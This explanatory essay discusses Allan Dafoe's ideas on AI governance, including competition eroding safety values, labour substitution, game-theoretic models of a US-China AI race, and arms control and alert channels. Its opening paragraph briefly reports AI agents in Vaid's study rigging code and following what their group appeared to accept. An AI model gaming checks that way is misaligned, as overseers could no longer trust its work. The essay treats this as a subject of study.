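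Their description fits a chatbot better than it fits the AI of late 2026, when many companies use models that plan, operate tools and act with little human direction. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi still call it a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But a principal has to worry about what an agent does, whether or not it has motives. Vaid's agents opened files, ran tests and rigged code. Their behavior also depended heavily on what their group appeared to accept, which is a reason to involve social scientists even if Farrell and Shalizi are wrong about agents.

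Dafoe also wanted people from outside AI research involved. He wrote in 2022 that AI researchers were doing almost all the work on alignment and control, although there were already exceptions. For example, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had applied law and economics to the problem in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. No contract between people can cover every eventuality, so courts and customs fill the gaps, but an AI with an incomplete objective has no such help unless someone builds it. Since Dafoe wrote, Kolt has used the law of agency, Vaid has used research on social norms, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) has treated value alignment as the principal-agent problem of economics, law and political science. These examples do not show what share of the work outsiders now do.

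### Complement or substitute

An intelligence technology can make human thinking more valuable or replace it. Mechanical calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, and made other mathematical skills more valuable. Dafoe thinks the balance between these two effects will shape inequality, workers' share of income and the rate of growth.

AI that replaces human work could speed up growth because people can build machines much faster than they can raise and train workers. In a standard economic model in which capital earns a third of income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%, because each worker can use only so many machines. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output, and their owners could reinvest the proceeds in more machines. Growth could then be very fast, and almost all the income would go to the owners.

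The best-known evidence of substitution so far concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records and found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Also in 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption across the American labour market as a whole.

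Both findings can be true, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment. Most of this evidence predates the strongest current models, so it is a poor guide to how far substitution will go. But it suggests that the same software can replace a beginner while helping an expert. That could eventually make AI harder to control too, because fewer beginners would gain the experience needed to check its work.

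### Value erosion

Dafoe's most general worry about competition is value erosion, the last of his four risk clusters. It starts with a trade-off between a value and performance. Suppose that two AI companies are competing for a $1 billion contract, and each could skip a month of safety testing that it values at $20 million. If skipping the testing raises a company's chance of winning by five percentage points, it gains $50 million on average, which is more than the testing is worth to it. Both companies therefore skip the testing, and neither ends up more likely to win than before. If this happens repeatedly, companies that insist on testing lose business, and the industry's habits and rules come to suit those that skip it. Dafoe fears that competition between firms, countries or autonomous AI systems could lock in undesirable values this way in the long run.

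Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition erodes values, is stronger than his present-day examples of it, which include privacy, relative equality and competitive markets. He also cites Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes show that foreign competition is a convenient argument for a large company, but not that it has eroded any of these values.

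When Dafoe presented the idea in an online essay in 2020, a commenter objected that competition often rewards safety. Parents pay extra for safe baby products, and people had voluntarily given up much of their privacy for better or cheaper services. Carmakers were slow to fit seat belts, but the commenter cited a figure that only 2% of Ford's customers chose them as a $27 option. In this view, competition makes AI dangerous only through externalities, meaning the harm an unsafe system does to outsiders.

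Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that does not help a company win. Competing companies will provide the safety that customers pay for and neglect the rest. This makes his claim true almost by definition, and leaves open how large the neglected part is. His stronger reply is that a contest creates an externality, because anything that improves one competitor's chances reduces another's. Competitors therefore put too much into winning, even if they bear all the risk themselves. The pressure is greatest when they are close together. In the example above, if a company were so far ahead that skipping the test would raise its chance of winning by only one percentage point, it would gain only $10 million by skipping the test, so it would keep it.

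### Will people still be needed?

Centuries of military and economic competition have left most people richer and freer, which seems to count against value erosion. Dafoe replies that earlier revolutions, such as the adoption of farming, did not obviously have this effect. He suggests that workers gained from industrialisation because they were needed. The same reasoning applies to freedom, since powerful states came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens. The trend could reverse if AI replaces more labour than it complements and governments need less support from their citizens.

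This is plausible, but things other than economic usefulness also protect people. Pensioners keep their votes and incomes in democracies that no longer need their work. Norway remained a democracy after oil gave its government a large income that didn't depend on citizens' labour, though it already had strong democratic institutions when the oil was found. Most adults still work in both examples, so they are limited evidence that people would be protected in a society where few do.

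Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues similarly argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in the others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.

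One objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see this coming and vote to stop it. That would help while votes still influenced policy, but a country that acted alone might fall behind its competitors. Each step can also look sensible at the time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that delegating to a capable agent with somewhat wrong goals can be rational if that agent can reach better opportunities than its principal could.

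### Does technology decide?

Critics call such arguments technological determinism, the view that technology drives history by a logic of its own. Many sociologists and historians of technology reject this view. These "social constructivists" study how particular inventions developed and find people with competing ideas and interests making choices. Some critics of AI companies similarly argue that calling artificial general intelligence inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives.

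Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on this dispute and returned to it in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Opponents of determinism say that technology opens a door but doesn't force us through it. Dafoe answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A society can ignore a new technology, but if another society gains an advantage from it, the first must eventually adopt it or risk losing its resources. Few people notice this pressure in daily life because wars are rare and governments and firms anticipate threats before anyone carries them out.

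Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government brought gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says the country lost the technology. This is an exaggeration, since historians such as David Howell have shown that peasants kept many guns to protect their crops from animals. But Japan's weapons did fall far behind the West's. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

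Dafoe chose Japan because it is an unusually clear case, so it shows that competition can override a society's choice, but not how often this happens. Japan's choice lasted for two centuries while the sea kept rivals away. Competition can force a society to make a change only if its competitors make it first, so an agreement among them could in principle give the protection that the sea gave Japan.

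Dafoe also allows that people can deliberately influence technology. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed attempts to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. This requires identifying two workable paths and predicting where each would lead, and he thinks both steps are hard. He still counts AI safety as one such attempt, and compares it to inventing the seat belt before the car.

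## Why are some AI problems harder to govern, and why is great-power rivalry the hardest?

Competitors who agree to restrain themselves need an institution that can hold them to it. Dafoe judges whether an institution fits a problem by first asking what externalities it has to manage and who bears them. With self-driving cars, the main externality is the danger that the driving software poses to other road users. Dafoe then asks six questions about the institution, and existing traffic agencies come close to passing on all six:

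- **Spatial remit.** Does its authority reach everywhere the effects do? A national agency covers the roads where the cars drive, although shared rules would help trade across borders.
- **Issue remit.** Is the problem part of its job? Vehicle safety already is, but the hacking of a whole fleet would be new.
- **Political remit.** Does it legitimately represent the people affected? Travellers, other road users and carmakers have different interests, but they all benefit from fewer crashes.
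- **Technical competence.** Does it understand the technology? Its staff would have to learn to test software in simulators and to use crash statistics from entire fleets.
- **Institutional competence.** Can it run the necessary procedures? Someone has to divide liability between the maker and the user, for example.
- **Influence.** Can it change people's incentives? An agency that can take a model off the road has plenty of influence.

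Commercial pressure led Uber's engineers to switch off an emergency brake. When a problem is well matched to the institutions that govern it, somebody has the authority to forbid that, even though the commercial pressure remains.

Institutions can also fail to solve a problem when almost everyone would gain from a solution. Dafoe's example is free digital access to old books in local libraries. A company was willing to scan the books, but Congress did not update copyright law, and the Department of Justice objected to a legal settlement that would have allowed only one company to scan them. Dafoe calls the books out of copyright, but the settlement mattered mostly for books that were out of print and still under copyright.

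### When a society disagrees about its goals

The six questions assume that people know what they want the institution to achieve. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not, the software had wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones.

Researchers later showed that some such difference is unavoidable when two groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. In that case, no system can make a flag equally reliable in both groups, miss the same share of reoffenders in both, and wrongly flag the same share of people who don't reoffend. The table shows why, using two invented groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend and the software misses 35% of reoffenders.

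| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone flagged (reoffenders are 60% of these) | 542 | 433 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Share of these wrongly flagged | 43% | 29% |

To bring group A's 43% down to 29%, a court would have to accept that flagged people in one group are likelier to reoffend than those in the other, or miss more of group A's reoffenders. Better predictions would narrow the gap, and Dafoe notes that researchers have sometimes improved a system on one measure without making it worse on another. But someone still has to decide which kind of equality matters most. People also dispute the reoffending rates, because these depend partly on whom the police arrest.

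Dafoe concludes that algorithmic bias is hard to govern because the political community has not agreed on principles for the decisions involved. Even a regulator with excellent engineers would face this lack of agreement.

Dafoe expects AI to create more of these disputes. When thousands of police officers each decide which cars to stop, a city council has little control over their choices. If software recommends the stops, the council can inspect and change the software's rules, so the rules become worth fighting over. He compares this to finding oil under a disputed border. He suggests that people may look back on the time before AI as one when officers, teachers, managers and ordinary citizens had a lot of autonomy.

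The same change makes abuses easier to find. ProPublica could measure the software's errors because it gave every defendant a score, whereas a judge's hunch leaves no such record. Dafoe accepts that more political control can be good or bad, but he expects AI to shift power from citizens to the state wherever the balance between them is uneasy.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Within a country, a court or legislature can impose a decision on people who disagree, but there is no authority above the great powers to make and enforce law. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. Under anarchy, each state relies on its own strength, which creates a security dilemma, where the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. For example, if one state builds missile defences, its rival may build more missiles to get through them.

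Agreeing on goals is not enough to solve the problem of great-power rivalry. Almost everyone thinks nuclear war would be terrible, but when Dafoe wrote, about 2,000 warheads were on high alert and the world was spending $2 trillion a year on its armed forces. An institution can also meet some of Dafoe's tests and still fail. The United Nations Security Council is responsible for dealing with threats to peace anywhere in the world, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

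Dafoe thinks "arms race" is a poor name for most of the competition over AI, which concerns supply chains, industry and prestige more than weapons. He fears this competition could become a race to the bottom, in which states cut corners on safety because they expect a decisive advantage from being first. In cyber warfare, for example, waiting for a human to approve each step might be too slow, so a state might deploy an unreliable system at scale and let it act alone.

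### How much risk would rivals accept?

Dafoe estimates how dangerous such a race could be using a game called the war of attrition. Two players want the same prize, and both suffer a growing loss until one gives up. In a race, that loss is the risk of disaster. In a standard version, each player privately values the prize at a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Each player then loses 1/6 on average, which is a third of the prize's average value of 1/2. If winning the race would be as good as nuclear war would be bad, losing a third of the prize's value means accepting a 33% chance of nuclear war.

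The 33% figure is an average, not a ceiling, although Dafoe writes that a leader should be willing to race "up to" this level. In the game's equilibrium, a player who values the prize at *v* holds out until the cost reaches −ln(1 − *v*) − *v*, which is 0.19 for a player with a value of 0.5 and 0.81 for one with a value of 0.8. The second player will hold out until the cost slightly exceeds the value of the prize, because past costs can't be recovered and only the next step matters. Against the first player, its cost would be only 0.19, since the cost stops rising when one side gives up. But if both players valued the prize very highly, the cost could go far beyond a third.

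The average also depends on what the players know. If both know that they value the prize equally, each gives up half its value on average in the symmetric equilibrium, which would mean a 50% risk. Dafoe also mentions a 50% figure, but it comes from a different model, of contests such as lobbying, in which the two players together spend half the prize's value.

However, the war of attrition also exaggerates the risk in one way, because the winner always keeps the prize, which nuclear war would destroy. Suppose victory is worth +1 and nuclear war −1, compared with the status quo. A leader who was certain to win and simply subtracted the risk from the prize would think any risk below 100% worth taking. If war also destroys the prize, the expected result at risk *p* is (1 − *p*) − *p*, which is positive only when the risk is below 50%. The model is therefore better evidence that rational leaders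 could accept an enormous risk than that the risk would be one in three.

Dafoe gives several reasons why real leaders might do worse than the model's players. They would be playing for the first time, like new bidders in an auction where the losers also pay, who can end up spending $100 on a $10 prize. They may be overconfident, or may care more about national honour or the survival of their regime than about the material stakes. They may be unable to see how much risk a rival is taking. Each side may also believe that its own systems are safer than its rival's, and take more risks in response to what looks like the rival's recklessness.

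### What knowing about a rival does

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled a race between two states in which a disaster leaves both with nothing. Each state has some level of research capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it gave up for safety, the more likely a disaster is.

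The danger depends largely on how much a small lead affects who wins. If luck matters more than effort, states gain little by cutting corners on safety, so they stay careful. If the slightly better performer always wins, and each side knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by a measure of enmity, up to 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety, but a lead of 0.45 leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

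Information about a rival can reduce the risk or increase it, because states compete less when they discover a large gap between them but cut back on safety when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when races are highly decisive.

Their historical cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s, Soviet boasts and mistaken American intelligence convinced the United States that it was far behind in long-range missiles, so it built them rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented much of this build-up. By contrast, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 openly demonstrated a capability close to America's, and President Eisenhower sped up a programme he had not treated as urgent. Because these are a few chosen cases and nobody can directly measure how decisive a race is,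 they show that the mechanisms are plausible but not how common each one is.

A model Dafoe helped build after writing the chapter is somewhat more hopeful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

### Is there a race?

These models assume two states that are both trying to win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, thinks China is not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

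Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Dafoe's co-authors, presents evidence against the idea that China is racing to build AGI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI applications through industry and never mentions AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort would require. American companies have used the supposed race to argue against safety rules and for government contracts. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

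There is strong evidence that China's published plans do not aim at a decisive victory through AGI. That evidence is less informative about secret plans, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. It also doesn't contradict Dafoe's more modest claim that great powers consider leadership in AI critical to their future wealth and power, since a country can compete hard to spread AI through its factories without racing to superintelligence.

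The sceptics agree with Dafoe that a real race would be dangerous. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that talk of a race could start one, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were driven partly by fear of a German atomic bomb, which Germany never built. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help if he had known Germany would fail.

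### Ways out

A state could stop racing on its own because the risk has become too great. Dafoe favours anything that helps leaders see the danger or makes it easier for them to back down. A rival may become more ambitious in response, but Dafoe expects this to cancel only part of the benefit. A state could also use force to end the race, though this may be as risky as the race itself.

Some Americans prefer to win the race by a wide margin. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a larger lead allows more safety, which gives his argument some support. But trying to gain a lead could provoke a close race, which is the most dangerous kind. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence,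 and that Washington would use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead this way, since it has opposed regulation on the grounds that America might lose ground to competitors.

Another way out is a verified agreement, which requires the parties to define which actions are too risky, find a way to detect them and agree on penalties. Inspection creates a trade-off between transparency and security, because an inspector who reads a laboratory's code to check for cyberweapons also learns how to copy or attack it. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that inspections could also make a decisive race worse if they reveal that two rivals are almost level. An agreement therefore needs to limit what states do as well as show how advanced they are.

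States could also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides gain by keeping the bargain, so no outside authority has to enforce it. But when the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range.

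Dafoe also suggests using an independent third party to write safety standards, handle sensitive information and judge whether states have complied, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. It could also direct the desire for prestige towards something more useful than winning. A stronger institution could impose sanctions or control dangerous materials itself, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected.

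### Harder to control than nuclear weapons

Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan in 2021 and concluded that military AI would probably be even harder to control than nuclear weapons. The chapter gives their six reasons.

| | Nuclear weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Easier to separate from peaceful uses | Harder to separate from peaceful uses |
| Value outside war | Much smaller | Very large economic and scientific value |
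| Diffusion | Fewer places have the materials and skills | Assets and innovation are spread around the world |
| Understanding the risk | Easier | Harder |
| Verification and control | Others can detect tests and restrict fuel and centrifuges | Cyberweapons are hard to detect, and computer hardware also has many peaceful uses |
| Gain from further progress | Levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack | May stay high, so states keep racing |

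Dafoe's evidence for the last row is out of date. He wrote that the 300th warhead adds little, and that China had therefore kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600. Nuclear competition does not level off as reliably as Dafoe thought, so this difference between the two technologies is smaller than it looks.

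Hardware is still the easiest part of AI to control. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, although it later allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip. These restrictions slow only China, whereas an arms control agreement would bind both countries. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A global authority would then have to monitor ordinary computers as well as large data centres.

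Dafoe warns that a political remedy for anarchy, such as this authority, could centralise too much power and, at worst, lead to global totalitarianism. A body strong enough to stop a great power from building AI would be hard to resist if the wrong people took it over, and nobody could move to a country outside its reach. Dafoe does not say how to make it both strong and accountable. He still suggests that humanity may not be able to flourish in the long run if great powers keep competing while technology grows more powerful. He admits that people who confidently predicted nuclear apocalypse on similar grounds were wrong.

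### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The two main rivals, the US and China, have started much smaller, agreeing at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two countries agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

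In November, Bessent said the dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the November talks as still to come. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

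An alert channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It also largely avoids the trade-off between transparency and security, because a state can report an incident without opening its laboratories. But the channel would have little of the influence that Dafoe's sixth test requires, because a warning does not limit what either country builds or reduce the reward for building it first. Bessent himself has written that the real threat to AI safety is letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.
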